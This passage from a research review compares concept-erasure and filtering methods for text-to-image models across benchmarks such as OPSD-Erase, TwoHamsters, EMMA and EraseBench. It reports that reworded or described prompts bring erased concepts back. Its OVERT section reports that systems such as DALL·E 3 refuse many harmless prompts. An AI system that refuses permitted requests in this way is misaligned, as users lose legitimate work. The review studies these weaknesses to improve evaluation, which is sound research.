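Most published results for erasure are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or its close relatives. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Z-Image, a 2025 generator with a different design.

OPSD-Erase addresses a weakness in how other methods train. CA trains on images from the original model, and UCE calculates new weights without generating any images. Changing the weights alters how images develop during generation, so the edited model reaches partly finished images that its training didn't cover. Zheng and colleagues measured how far the edited models' steps were from the intended safe ones. CA's error grew as its images moved away from the original model's, while UCE and SPM had sizeable errors throughout.

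OPSD-Erase therefore trains on the edited model's own partly finished images. The edited model starts generating an image from an unsafe prompt. At each partly finished image x, the program compares its next step with the step that a frozen copy of the original model would take from the same x with a safe prompt. Training reduces the sum of the squared differences over all steps:

loss = Σ ½ ‖ edited model's step from x with the unsafe prompt − original model's step from x with the safe prompt ‖²

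For unrelated prompts, both models receive the same text, so the training teaches the edited model to go on drawing them as before.

The table gives the percentage of I2P images that Q16 flagged. The last column shows results for a version of ESD that Zheng and colleagues adapted to Z-Image.

| Category | Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | Stable Diffusion 1.4, OPSD-Erase | Z-Image, unedited | Z-Image, OPSD-Erase | Z-Image, adapted ESD |
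|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.2 | 4.7 | 19.0 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Harassment | 19.7 | 4.2 | 11.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Violence | 40.1 | 5.9 | 11.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Self-harm | 35.5 | 3.8 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 54.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Shocking images | 42.1 | 6.4 | 20.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activity | 19.4 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| All | 35.6 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

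The relative reduction was 89% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 66% on Z-Image. Both models ended at about 4%, so the difference in reduction comes almost entirely from their starting rates. False alarms could make up much of the remaining 4%.

Z-Image's low starting rate does not necessarily contradict Friedrich and colleagues' finding that newer models produce more unsafe images, because they used a different set of prompts. People found the I2P prompts through images that Stable Diffusion had generated, and Z-Image may not share the associations that made those prompts produce inappropriate images.

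The method looks suitable for concept combinations, because the developer chooses a complete unsafe prompt and a complete safe one. The unsafe prompt could describe a child with wine and the safe one the same child with milk, while unrelated prompts could be used to preserve images of adults with wine. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, but they did erase ten everyday concepts from Z-Image at once, including wine, which they replaced with milk. The share of images in which a vision-language model detected wine fell from 76% to zero, but the altered model would presumably also produce milk when prompted for an adult with wine.

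### A low rate from a broken generator

The adapted ESD had the lowest inappropriate rate on Z-Image, 1.3% against 4.1% for OPSD-Erase, but it made the model much worse at following prompts, which GenEval measures. Z-Image's GenEval score was 61.2 before erasure, 55.2 after OPSD-Erase and 14.5 after the adapted ESD. Zheng and colleagues therefore do not count the adapted ESD's result as successful erasure.

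The damage to benign utility was less clear on DPG, another test of how well images follow prompts, where the score fell only from 86.3 to 81.2. A paper that reported only the inappropriate rate and DPG could have presented the adapted ESD as a success.

The collapse seems to come from erasing too much at once. GenEval stayed at 54.1 when the adapted ESD targeted only sexual content, but fell to 15.2 when it targeted the ten everyday concepts. The model still drew an umbrella for half of the prompts that asked for one, so erasure may damage image generation without fully removing its targets. The inventors of a competing method made this adaptation, and tuning ESD for Z-Image might avoid the collapse.

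Judges could detect such failures if they also checked whether the image matched the rest of the prompt. For a prompt about a teenager with a gun on a farm, a good result would show a teenager on a farm without a gun.

### The same method in different papers

Several methods appear in more than one of these studies, always tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts from I2P. The table compares their relative reductions in percent.

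| Method | Schramowski and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 77 | 92 | 63 | – |
| Negative prompts | 54 | 74 | 45 | – |
| ESD | – | 6 | 51 | 66 |
| UCE | – | 23 | – | 56 |
| MACE | – | 33 | – | 84 |

The results for ESD range from 6% to 66%. Although Chen and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues both used the ESD-u variant, their lists of words to erase, judges and selections of prompts differed. Negative prompts performed far better than ESD in the first paper but slightly worse in the second.

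The unedited model's results also vary between studies. For sexual content in I2P, Schramowski and colleagues report a rate of 35%, Zheng and colleagues 54.5% and Jeon and colleagues 63%. Zheng and colleagues state that some of their figures for older methods follow an earlier paper's protocol, and at least one looks odd. In their table, Safe Latent Diffusion almost doubles the rate for hate, from 21.2% to 41.1%, whereas Schramowski and colleagues found that every setting lowered it. Comparisons within one study are more reliable if the researchers ran all the methods themselves.

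### What an average hides about one theme

The overall reduction in inappropriate images does not show whether a safety measure works on a particular theme. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts with one image each, and 20 of the prompts are about underage drinking. The unedited model produces 400 inappropriate images, including 18 from those 20 prompts. A safety measure reduces the total to 100, a 75% reduction, but all 18 images of underage drinking remain. If the measure had removed those 18 images as well, the total would have been 82, and the overall reduction would have been 79.5%.

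An average can also make a method look worse than it is for a particular purpose. CA removed only 28% of unsafe images when Chen and colleagues applied it to all three themes, but 79% of violent images when violence was its only target. A developer who cared mainly about violence might reject CA because of the 28% figure, even though the 79% figure is more relevant.

Finer categories help only if they match the theme being measured. Results for the weapons and conflicts category of T2I-RiskyPrompt would be more informative about guns than an average over I2P, but they would still group armed children with soldiers. To measure underage weapon use, evaluators need a separate set of prompts on that theme.

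## A larger test of harmless concepts that become harmful together

HarmfulCmb has 1,000 prompts for harmful concept combinations. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, by Zhang and colleagues, introduced a larger benchmark called TwoHamsters in April 2026, with about 20,000 prompts covering 51 pairs of concepts. Each concept in a pair is acceptable on its own, but the researchers judged that the two together convey something harmful. They named the benchmark after hamsters because these solitary animals may fight to the death when they have to share a cage.

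### The 51 pairs

The researchers had a language model play people of different ages, races, religions, genders and occupations, and propose combinations. Experts kept 51 pairs and sorted them into six risk categories: hate speech and discrimination (14 pairs), violence and physical harm (12), regulated goods and restricted activities (9), societal harm and public crisis (8), sexual exploitation and adult content (5), and harassment and defamation (3).

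Four pairs include a child. Two are in the regulated goods category: a child with a wine bottle, and a child with an arcade, which represents underage gambling. The other two are in sexual exploitation and disturbing imagery. The remaining seven pairs in regulated goods represent using or making drugs, smoking on a campus, gambling and drink-driving. No pair includes a firearm, and the three that include a knife or a razor represent self-harm or cruelty to animals. TwoHamsters therefore has only one pair for underage drinking and doesn't test underage weapon use.

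Some pairs are debatable. Many arcades, for example, welcome children and have no gambling machines. Even the child with the wine bottle has caused some confusion. An earlier version of the paper listed this pair under hate, but also used pictures of it to show that edited models could still draw unrelated subjects. A clear picture of the pair therefore counted as a failure in the benchmark but as a sign of good quality in the illustration.

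Another language model, Qwen-Flash, helped write roughly 100,000 candidate prompts, including prompts for each concept alone. Software removed near-duplicates, and the researchers kept a prompt only if FLUX.1, a strong open-weight generator, rendered its concepts recognisably. This favours FLUX.1 in any comparison of how well models follow the prompts. Three experts checked the material, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.73 (AC1). The researchers did all the labelling themselves, so outsiders might agree less often.

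Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier called MCCU-ViT to judge the images from 13 models. It adds three small classifiers to a CLIP image encoder. Two of them identify the two concepts, and the third assigns a risk category.

### Defense, alignment and conditional defense

An image counts as harmful in this test only if both concepts appear and their combination is unsafe. The benchmark uses three rates to separate safe behaviour from poor drawing:

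- The defense rate is the share of all images that do not show the harmful combination.
- The alignment rate is the share of all images in which both concepts appear.
- The conditional defense rate is the share of safe images among those in which both concepts appear.

The three are linked. Every harmful image contains both concepts, so the share of harmful images is the alignment rate multiplied by the share of those aligned images that are unsafe:

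1 − defense = alignment × (1 − conditional defense)

Rearranging gives:

conditional defense = 1 − (1 − defense) ÷ alignment

Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a defense rate of 58.54% and an alignment rate of 48.59%, so the formula gives 1 − 0.4146 ÷ 0.4859, or 14.67%. FLUX.1 had a defense rate of 1.57% and an alignment rate of 99.35%, which gives 1 − 0.9843 ÷ 0.9935, or 0.93%. Both results match the published conditional rates. The table converts these percentages into counts for 10,000 images from each model.

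| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both concepts appear, harmful | 4,146 | 9,843 |
| Both concepts appear, safe | 713 | 92 |
| At least one concept missing | 5,141 | 65 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 appears far safer than FLUX.1 largely because it often fails to draw what the prompt asked for. It produced 5,854 images free of the harmful combination, against 157 for FLUX.1, but 5,141 of its 5,854 (88%) lack at least one of the concepts in the prompt. If it had drawn both concepts as often as FLUX.1, and still avoided the harmful combination in the same share of those images, its defense rate would have been about 15%. By this calculation, missing concepts account for 43 of the 57 percentage points between the two models.

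That failure rate leaves little protection against a persistent user. If each image independently has a 41% chance of being harmful, someone who tries three seeds has an 80% chance of getting at least one harmful image.

### Do models that follow prompts better produce more harm?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better prompt-following makes models more vulnerable. The earlier version of their paper reports results for ten models, though its rates differ somewhat from those in the current version. The defense rate fell from 41% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.5% for FLUX.1, while a score for drawing harmless concepts rose from about 90% to almost 100%. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.93.

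Part of that correlation follows from the definition. An image with a missing concept can never count as harmful, so a model that omits fewer concepts will tend to have a lower defense rate. The risk is still real, because users of the better model receive more harmful images. Janus-Pro doesn't fit the pattern well. It drew harmless concepts only slightly better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but its defense rate was 19%, less than half as high.

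The judge may also push the conditional rate towards zero. In the earlier version, the program assigns a pair's risk category when MCCU-ViT detects both concepts with high confidence. Under this rule, a child asleep on a sofa near an unopened bottle of wine would count as harmful. The current version mentions only that the judge combines its three classifiers' outputs. If the old rule still applies, any model that draws both concepts clearly will have a conditional rate close to zero, and FLUX.1's 0.93% mostly reflects how clearly it draws them.

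The researchers also tested systems that accept pictures as well as text, including OpenAI's GPT-image-2. They report that harmful combinations still occur when a user supplies harmless pictures to merge or asks for a harmless addition to an existing picture.

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with other prompts and judges. They based each group of tests on one harmful scene and adapted it to different kinds of input. One version had only text, while another had harmless pictures and an instruction to merge them. Three vision-language models judged the results, and their average severity ratings correlated at 0.96 with people's ratings. The table shows the percentage of unsafe results for the five systems that could perform both tasks.

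| System | Text only | Merging pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 43.5 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 28.2 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 26.1 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6 | 28.5 |

The three open systems at the bottom produced fewer unsafe images when they had to merge pictures, possibly because they merged them badly. Lee and colleagues point out that their risk scores do not distinguish safety from failure to follow instructions.

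GPT-5's results suggest that a better generator isn't necessarily more dangerous. It had the lowest rate of unsafe images from text, partly because the service blocks some requests outright, and blocked requests count as safe. FLUX.1 was tested without such a service. A model that follows prompts well can produce harmful combinations, but how often users receive them also depends on refusals and filters.

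Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between rates of unsafe images and scores on GenEval, the test of prompt-following described earlier. This is weak support because they list only four models, and with so few, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong nearly half the time. The text-only rates give about 0.53, but the average image rates printed beside the GenEval scores give about −0.3, and those averages cover different tasks for different models.

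A model can also score well on image quality while failing to follow prompts. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that the usual measures are too coarse to reveal when a safety-tuned model gets objects, counts or relationships wrong. A model that often leaves out the wine bottle may therefore score well on both safety and quality.

### Filters miss many combinations

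Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker caught none of the harmful images in TwoHamsters, while Q16 caught 52.93%. Q16's total was almost the same in the earlier version of the test, where it caught 92% of violent images and 88% of self-harm images, but only 8% of sexual ones. Knives and flames look threatening even out of context, but ordinary food used for sexual innuendo does not.

LlavaGuard, the vision-language judge trained for safety, caught 41% in that earlier test. A text filter that checked only the prompts caught 82%. These figures do not include false alarms, so the text filter may also have blocked many harmless prompts. In one sense the test was unfair to the filters, since nobody had designed them for such combinations.

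MCCU-ViT caught 99.5% of the harmful images in the earlier test, where it had seen the same pairs during training, but Zhang and colleagues found that detectors trained on their data did worse on pairs they had not seen. A developer who trains a filter on images of children with wine can't assume that it will recognise children with cigarettes.

Recent general-purpose models may do better. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, tested whether judges could recognise sets of pictures that are harmless individually but together suggest something harmful, such as a suicide or a drug deal. Their test had 287 harmful sets and 287 harmless ones. They also trained a model, MiShield-8B, for the task.

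| Judge | Harmful sets caught (%) | Harmless sets wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's moderation service | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16.4 | 3.5 |
| Baidu's moderation service | 22.0 | 3.5 |
| Tencent's moderation service | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1 | 32.8 |
| MiShield-8B | 92.0 | 9.8 |

The commercial moderation services missed most of the harmful sets, which supports the finding about filters. The large models caught most of the harmful sets, though Claude Opus 4.6 also flagged a third of the harmless ones.

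Two features of the experiment exaggerate the gap. The moderation services take one image at a time, so Lv and colleagues joined each set into a single picture. GPT-5.4 caught only 58.5% of the harmful sets in that form. The researchers also used the three large models' answer as the label whenever all three agreed, and people labelled the remaining sets. Any errors the models shared could have entered the labels as correct answers. The task also differs from judging one generated image, where both concepts are already in the same scene.

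### COGFD's retest on SDXL

COGFD, the method that Nie and colleagues designed for concept combinations, produced the fewest inappropriate images on all ten themes in their own experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested it again on SDXL, a larger and newer version of Stable Diffusion. It raised the defense rate from 22.75% to 37.57%, which means the share of harmful images fell from 77% to 62%, a relative reduction of only 19%. The conditional defense rate rose from 6.22% to 11.78%.

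KSCU, a method that focuses on key steps of the denoising process, reached a defense rate of 44.62%, or a relative reduction of 28%. It also caused some loss on harmless concepts. The paper's text describes this loss as the largest of any method, but the table shows a larger one for RECE. ESD had the best conditional rate, but no method came close to solving the problem.

In both comparisons, the winning method came from researchers who ran the test. Nie and colleagues developed COGFD, and several of the TwoHamsters researchers developed KSCU. Researchers usually know best how to tune their own method, so the comparisons may favor these two, though this doesn't make either result wrong.

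The conditional rate is a questionable measure of erasure. COGFD trains a model not to draw two concepts together, so if a prompt asks for a child and a wine bottle, an image of the child without the bottle is a success, but the conditional rate leaves it out. Applying the formula above to the averages suggests that the alignment rate fell from about 82% to 71%. This estimate is rough because the researchers averaged each rate over the pairs, but it implies that about ten of the fifteen points COGFD gained came from images in which at least one concept no longer appeared. Whether that is good depends on how well the model still draws each concept when a prompt asks for it alone.

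The current test covers ten pairs, although one passage in the paper gives the number as four. The earlier version used four and reports them separately. The table shows defense rates in percent.

| Method | Sexual innuendo | Bathing and cameras | Insult to Muslims | Racist stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SDXL | 11.0 | 32.4 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| COGFD | 14.4 | 36.9 | 16.4 | 74.2 |
| KSCU | 35.7 | 48.7 | 35.3 | 24.2 |
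| ESD | 32.7 | 40.5 | 21.6 | 8.2 |
| UCE | 66.3 | 31.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

COGFD gained 74 points on the racist stereotype but fewer than ten on each of the others. UCE gained 55 points on sexual innuendo and almost none on the others. With results this uneven, replacing one or two pairs could change the ranking. COGFD and KSCU averaged nearly the same over the four pairs, at 35.5% and 36.0%. None of the four pairs involves minors, weapons or alcohol, so the table gives no direct evidence about those themes.

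In this version, COGFD did little harm to the single concepts. The score for drawing harmless concepts fell by 3.5 points for the racist stereotype, where erasure worked best, and by less than 1.5 points or not at all for the other pairs. Nie and colleagues also measured small side effects.

### Why the two results differ

COGFD's list of related combinations probably gave it an advantage in the original experiment, where the test combinations differed from the erased one. In TwoHamsters, every harmful prompt for a pair contains the same two concepts, so the list helps much less. ESD did worse than COGFD on all ten original themes but better on three of the four pairs above, as we would expect if much of COGFD's original lead came from its list.

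The base model also changed, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in Nie and colleagues' test to SDXL. Version 1.5 performed almost exactly like version 1.4 in the earlier TwoHamsters test. Version 1.4 drew both concepts in about half of its images, compared with roughly 82% for unedited SDXL, so erasure has more to remove from SDXL. Zhang and colleagues suspect that current methods also have trouble breaking the links between words and pictures in larger models. That could explain why SDXL still produced so many harmful images after every method, but not why KSCU did better than COGFD on the same model.

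Default settings may have contributed, since COGFD was developed on the older model. Defaults can easily affect results. For example, the version of COGFD in eval-learn, a separate toolkit for testing erasure methods, includes ready-made combinations only for nudity and violence. Users have to supply their own for anything else, and someone who skipped that step would be testing a weaker version of COGFD.

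Another possible explanation, though the weakest, is that the themes suit COGFD less well. A language model can easily list other ways to show underage drinking, but it is harder to list alternatives to a picture whose offensive meaning depends on one particular object and a particular history of racism or religious insult. However, COGFD's best result was on a stereotype of this kind.

People counted the images in the original experiment, while MCCU-ViT counted them in the retest. Three experts also rated 500 images from TwoHamsters and 500 from HarmfulCmb, whose themes include underage drinking and underage weapon use. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with MCCU-ViT's scores on TwoHamsters but only 0.49 on HarmfulCmb. MCCU-ViT's scores therefore account for only about a quarter of the variation in the experts' ratings on HarmfulCmb (0.49² ≈ 0.24). If COGFD kept both concepts but moved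 the child away from the wine, a person might judge the image acceptable while MCCU-ViT still flagged it.

The lack of a list advantage and the newer base model seem the most likely causes, but the published results can't separate their effects from the judge's. Researchers could separate them by running COGFD on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, with the HarmfulCmb prompts and the same list of combinations each time. Every method would need access to that list, and people would have to do the counting without knowing which model made each image.

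## Reworded prompts and damage to harmless images

A safety measure may achieve a low inappropriate rate by responding only to particular words, so the unwanted images return when someone rewords the request. It may also suppress harmless images that resemble the unwanted ones. An evaluator who only counts inappropriate images from one set of prompts will miss both problems.

### Describing a concept without naming it

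To erase dogs, methods such as ESD, UCE and MACE target the word "dog". But a prompt can also evoke a dog through words such as "tail" and "playful", and the edit may leave the links between those words and images of dogs largely intact.

Wei and colleagues measured this weakness with their benchmark EMMA. It covers 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and the seven harm categories of I2P. They evaluate each erasure method on five dimensions, with 13 metrics in total:

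- Erasing ability (five metrics) is how often the concept stays out of the image when the prompt contains its name, its name joined to another word, a synonym, a short description or a long description.
- Retaining ability (two metrics) is how often the model still draws other concepts, either random or similar to the erased one.
- Efficiency (three metrics) covers the time needed to erase a concept, the time needed to generate an image, and the amount of computation.
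- Image quality (one metric) is FID.
- Bias (two metrics) is how much closer the model's pictures of "a person" are to its pictures of men than of women, and of white people than of Black or Asian people.

ChatGPT wrote the descriptions. One for a dog begins "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". To check that the descriptions were clear, Wei and colleagues gave 94 of them to four native English speakers, who had to pick the intended concept from five options. They chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones.

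The table shows how often a classifier still found the erased object in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last two columns give the relative reduction from the unedited model. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Object present, named | Object present, long description | Reduction, named | Reduction, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 94.3 | 76.8 | – | – |
| MACE | 1.4 | 29.5 | 99 | 62 |
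| ESD | 10.3 | 38.3 | 89 | 50 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 26.2 | 82 | 66 |
| CA | 83.5 | 78.8 | 11 | −3 |

MACE almost completely removed objects when the prompt named them, but they still appeared in nearly 30% of the images when the prompt described them at length. UCE did worse than MACE and ESD on names but better than both on long descriptions. The ranking of these three methods therefore depends on whether an evaluator tests names or descriptions.

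Interpreting MACE's result requires the unedited model's as a baseline. MACE kept celebrities out of 97.6% of the images from long descriptions, but the unedited model already failed to draw them in 92.5%.

The effect of erasure weakened even more for the harm categories. When prompts named the category, MACE reduced the share of flagged images from 52.9% to 18.6%, a relative reduction of 65%. When prompts were long descriptions, it reduced the share only from 39.4% to 34.5%, or 12%. But Wei and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep these descriptions subtle and "fully safe", so many of the flagged images may have been false alarms, which would make the reduction look smaller than it was.

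The object classifier was also less accurate on images from the edited models. Wei and colleagues compared its list of objects in each image with a list made by people, scoring the match from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average score was 0.97 for the unedited model and 0.68 for three edited ones. Part of the drop may come from the prompts, since the unedited model received only names while the edited models also received descriptions.

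EMMA's objects include wine glasses, bottles and knives, but no people, so it does not test whether a child with a drink reappears when the prompt describes the scene indirectly. COGFD's list of related combinations should help with synonyms, but it cannot include every possible description.

### Categories and adjectives

Developers may prefer to erase a whole category, such as weapons, instead of listing pistols, rifles and every other kind. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether erasing a category removes its members. Its benchmark, Side Effect Evaluation, uses the same 79 objects as EMMA and sorts them into 11 categories, such as vehicles and food. Each prompt names an object and can include adjectives for its size, colour and material. Each adjective has three options or can be left out, which gives 64 prompts per object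 (4 × 4 × 4) and 5,056 in total. The researchers generated four images per prompt with each model.

The tests covered UCE, MACE, SPM, ESD, AU and RECE, which calculates new weights directly, as UCE does. With "vehicle" erased, prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before erasure. For food, the range was 88% to 94%, compared with 94% before. Erasure worked better on kitchen items, where the rate fell from 95% to between 59% and 66%. In seven of the 11 categories, the rate stayed above 80% for every method. If erasing "weapon" works about as well as erasing "vehicle", it would do little to stop a model from drawing a teenager with a rifle.

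Adding adjectives to the prompt also weakened erasure. When the researchers erased an individual object, a classifier still found it in 23% to 34% of images, averaged over the object's prompts, compared with 93% for the unedited model. The more the prompt differed from the original wording, the more often the erased object appeared. In one example, every method shown removed the bird when the prompt was "a bird" but not when it was "a red bird".

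Saha and colleagues also tried erasing all 63 variants of an object formed with adjectives. Erasing the variants one at a time suppressed the object better than erasing them all at once. A developer with a long list of combinations for underage drinking may therefore get different results depending on whether they erase them one at a time or together.

These failures all involve ordinary language, and prompts that someone has optimized to defeat erasure can raise the inappropriate rate further.

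### Damage to similar and related concepts

Erasing a concept can fail to block reworded prompts and also damage harmless images. In EMMA, the unedited model drew about 94% of both random objects and objects similar to the one to be erased. After erasure with MACE, it still drew 91.6% of random objects but only 79.4% of similar ones. With ESD, the figures were 87.8% and 74.6%. Erasing bicycles, for example, made the model worse at drawing motorbikes.

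Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, examined this damage more closely with EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. They grouped these by four kinds of relationship: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles, specific concepts and their broader or neighbouring ones (goldfish and guppy), and things often mentioned together (cup and saucer). For each concept, they used more than ten prompts and ten seeds per prompt.

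The table shows how often CLIP recognised the expected concept, in percent. The first two columns of figures come from the test of similar-looking objects. Receler adds small layers to the model and trains them to remove the concept.

| Method | Erased object | Similar-looking objects | Objects often mentioned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 86.1 |
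| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 70.7 |
| AU | 8.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 57.5 |

UCE did the least damage but left the erased object recognisable in 42% of images. The other methods erased more but lost about 20 percentage points on similar objects. The last column matters for combinations of concepts because the damaged objects need not look like the erased one. A saucer doesn't look much like a cup, but the two words often appear in the same captions, as do "wine" and "dinner".

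Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of images, each with one from the unedited model and one from UCE in random order. The prompts asked for concepts that UCE was supposed to preserve. The participants usually preferred the quality of the unedited model's images and found fewer distortions in them. The difference was smaller for how well the images matched their labels. UCE may therefore keep a related concept recognisable but reduce the quality of the image.

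Adding related concepts to the list that the method protects can reduce the damage to them, but it can also weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues protected tigers, panthers and other relatives while erasing cats, images of the relatives improved but cats gradually reappeared. A developer who erases images of children with wine and protects images of adults with wine could face the same problem, especially if the protected adults look young.

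It isn't always clear what a model should preserve. EraseBench, which includes some sensitive concepts, pairs "gun", a concept to erase, with "weapon", a related concept to keep. If the edited model draws a gun when prompted for a weapon, the image could count as successfully preserving "weapon" even though the model has failed to erase "gun".

The damage also depends on the test. Saha and colleagues found that UCE reduced recognition of concepts outside the erased set from 92% to 67%, while in EMMA, recognition of random objects fell only from 94% to 93%. Both teams used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same 79 objects. The prompts with adjectives were harder, and some of the erasures targeted phrases such as "blue couch", which share a word with many harmless prompts.

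### Scenes that no longer fit together

A model may still draw every object but put them together wrongly. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) tested for this problem across a range of methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It used GenEval and a similar benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, to check whether colours and other attributes were on the right objects, whether objects were in the right places, and whether the number of objects was correct. Methods that erased nudity strongly often did worse on all three checks, while methods that preserved composition often failed to erase nudity reliably.

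This is a tendency across methods, so it doesn't prove that strong erasure must damage composition. In the study's printed examples, ACE and SPM kept the structure of scenes, while SALUN and a method called EraseDiff lost objects or produced nearly the same scene from different seeds. This repetition would be easy to miss in a count of inappropriate images, because harmless scenes aren't counted even when they are repetitive.

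Saha and colleagues measured one such fault, in which the model applies the erased object's adjective to another object. After they erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce blue plants. The adjective was applied to the wrong object in 35% of the unedited model's images and in 52% to 61% after erasure.

Mistakes like these could turn a harmless prompt about minors into an inappropriate image. For example, a user might request a picture of a young girl with lemonade beside her grandfather, who has a beer. If the model confuses who has which drink, the girl gets the beer. If it applies "young" to the grandfather instead, the picture shows a boy drinking. The researchers tested only sizes, colours and materials, so nobody knows how often models would misplace words about age. An evaluator who looks for inappropriate images only among the results of harmful prompts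 would miss these images.

### Why nearby topics suffer

In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) looked for the cause in the embeddings that a text encoder produces from prompts. They compiled 210 harmful terms, 30 for each of seven categories, and 180 ordinary terms about subjects such as nature and food. They also collected 150 "safety-adjacent" terms, which are harmless but close to harmful topics. These cover combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery.

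The researchers then trained a simple classifier to separate the embeddings of harmful terms from those of ordinary ones. It recognised 94.5% of the harmful terms held back from training. It wrongly flagged 27.0% of the safety-adjacent terms, about eight times the 3.4% rate for ordinary terms.

The classifier made these errors on words, so a safety measure wouldn't necessarily spoil 27% of the corresponding pictures. The classifier might also have made fewer mistakes if its training examples had included some safety-adjacent terms. But many safety measures lack such examples too, because developers give them a list of harmful terms and, at most, some unrelated harmless ones.

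The arithmetic of one common approach shows how the damage arises. Some safety measures remove a "harmful direction" from the embedding of every prompt. If e is the embedding and u is a direction of length 1, the new embedding is:

e′ = e − (e · u)u

If an embedding e has length 1, the measure removes a share (e · u)² of its squared length. Suppose e · u is 0.8 for a violent phrase, 0.5 for "military museum" and 0.1 for "apple". The measure then removes 64% of the squared length for the violent phrase, 25% for "military museum" and 1% for "apple". "Military museum" loses much more than "apple" because its embedding points partly in the same direction as the violent phrase.

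Removing a single direction is also not enough, because the 210 harmful terms spread over about 187 directions by the researchers' measure. Removing more directions covers more harmful content, but it also disturbed the safety-adjacent terms more and eventually affected ordinary ones.

Park and colleagues therefore propose CALM, which pairs harmful terms with harmless counterparts. It changes a prompt only where the prompt lies closer to the harmful side, and moves it just far enough towards the counterpart. On 379 I2P prompts, CALM reduced the average rate across the seven harm categories from 37.8% to 15.9%, as measured with a vision-language model. The evidence that it leaves nearby topics intact is weaker, consisting mainly of a few pictures printed in the paper and comparisons between embeddings.

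The safety-adjacent list includes museum exhibits, ceremonial swords and ancient armor. A measure against weapons could easily damage harmless images of these subjects, for example by removing a musket from a museum display case.

"Family dinner", "child" and "playing" are all on the list of ordinary terms, so a measure against the seven broad categories should seldom affect images generated from them. A measure against underage drinking is more likely to, because an image of a family dinner with wine may contain a child, a glass and a bottle, and differ from the theme only in who is drinking. Similarly, an image of a child playing with a water pistol closely resembles underage weapon use. Evaluators therefore need to choose harmless test prompts separately for each theme.

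### Blocking harmless requests

Filters can cause similar damage without changing the model, by refusing a harmless request or blacking out the image. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, in nine categories including violence, self-harm and illegal activity. One prompt is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft. FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL·E 3 refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it.

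Cheng and colleagues compared how often systems refused a smaller set of 1,800 harmless prompts with how often they responded safely to 1,785 harmful prompts. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless image. Systems that responded safely more often also tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

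The refusal rates overstate how often ordinary users are refused, because the researchers kept prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. The products tested date from 2025 or earlier. The service around a model also greatly affects refusals. In the same study, DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless prompts about private individuals through its programming interface and 88% through the ChatGPT website.

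Rewriting the prompts reduced refusals but often changed the prompts' meaning. For example, a user who asks for a picture of a museum musket might instead receive a painting of the museum's entrance.

### What to report beside an inappropriate rate

An inappropriate rate for one theme needs at least three other measures beside it, all with the unedited model's results for comparison:

- The inappropriate rate on prompts that describe the theme without using the words the measure targets.
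- The share of nearby harmless prompts that produce a correct and harmless picture, with refusals and blank images counted as failures.
- A score for composition on ordinary scenes, such as GenEval.

FID cannot replace the last two. When ESD erased objects in EMMA, FID improved from 42.9 to 34.8, even though the model's ability to draw similar objects fell by 20 percentage points. Testing each concept alone, as in TwoHamsters, would also miss the damage to a model that can still draw a child and a bottle of wine separately but can no longer draw a family dinner. Zheng and colleagues detected the collapsed generator in their comparison because they reported benign utility alongside the rate at which erased concepts appeared.

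The table shows invented results for three measures against underage drinking, in percent.

| | Unedited model | Measure A | Measure B | Measure C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate, theme named | 80 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Inappropriate, theme described | 60 | 42 | 15 | 2 |
| Nearby harmless prompts drawn correctly | 90 | 86 | 82 | 30 |
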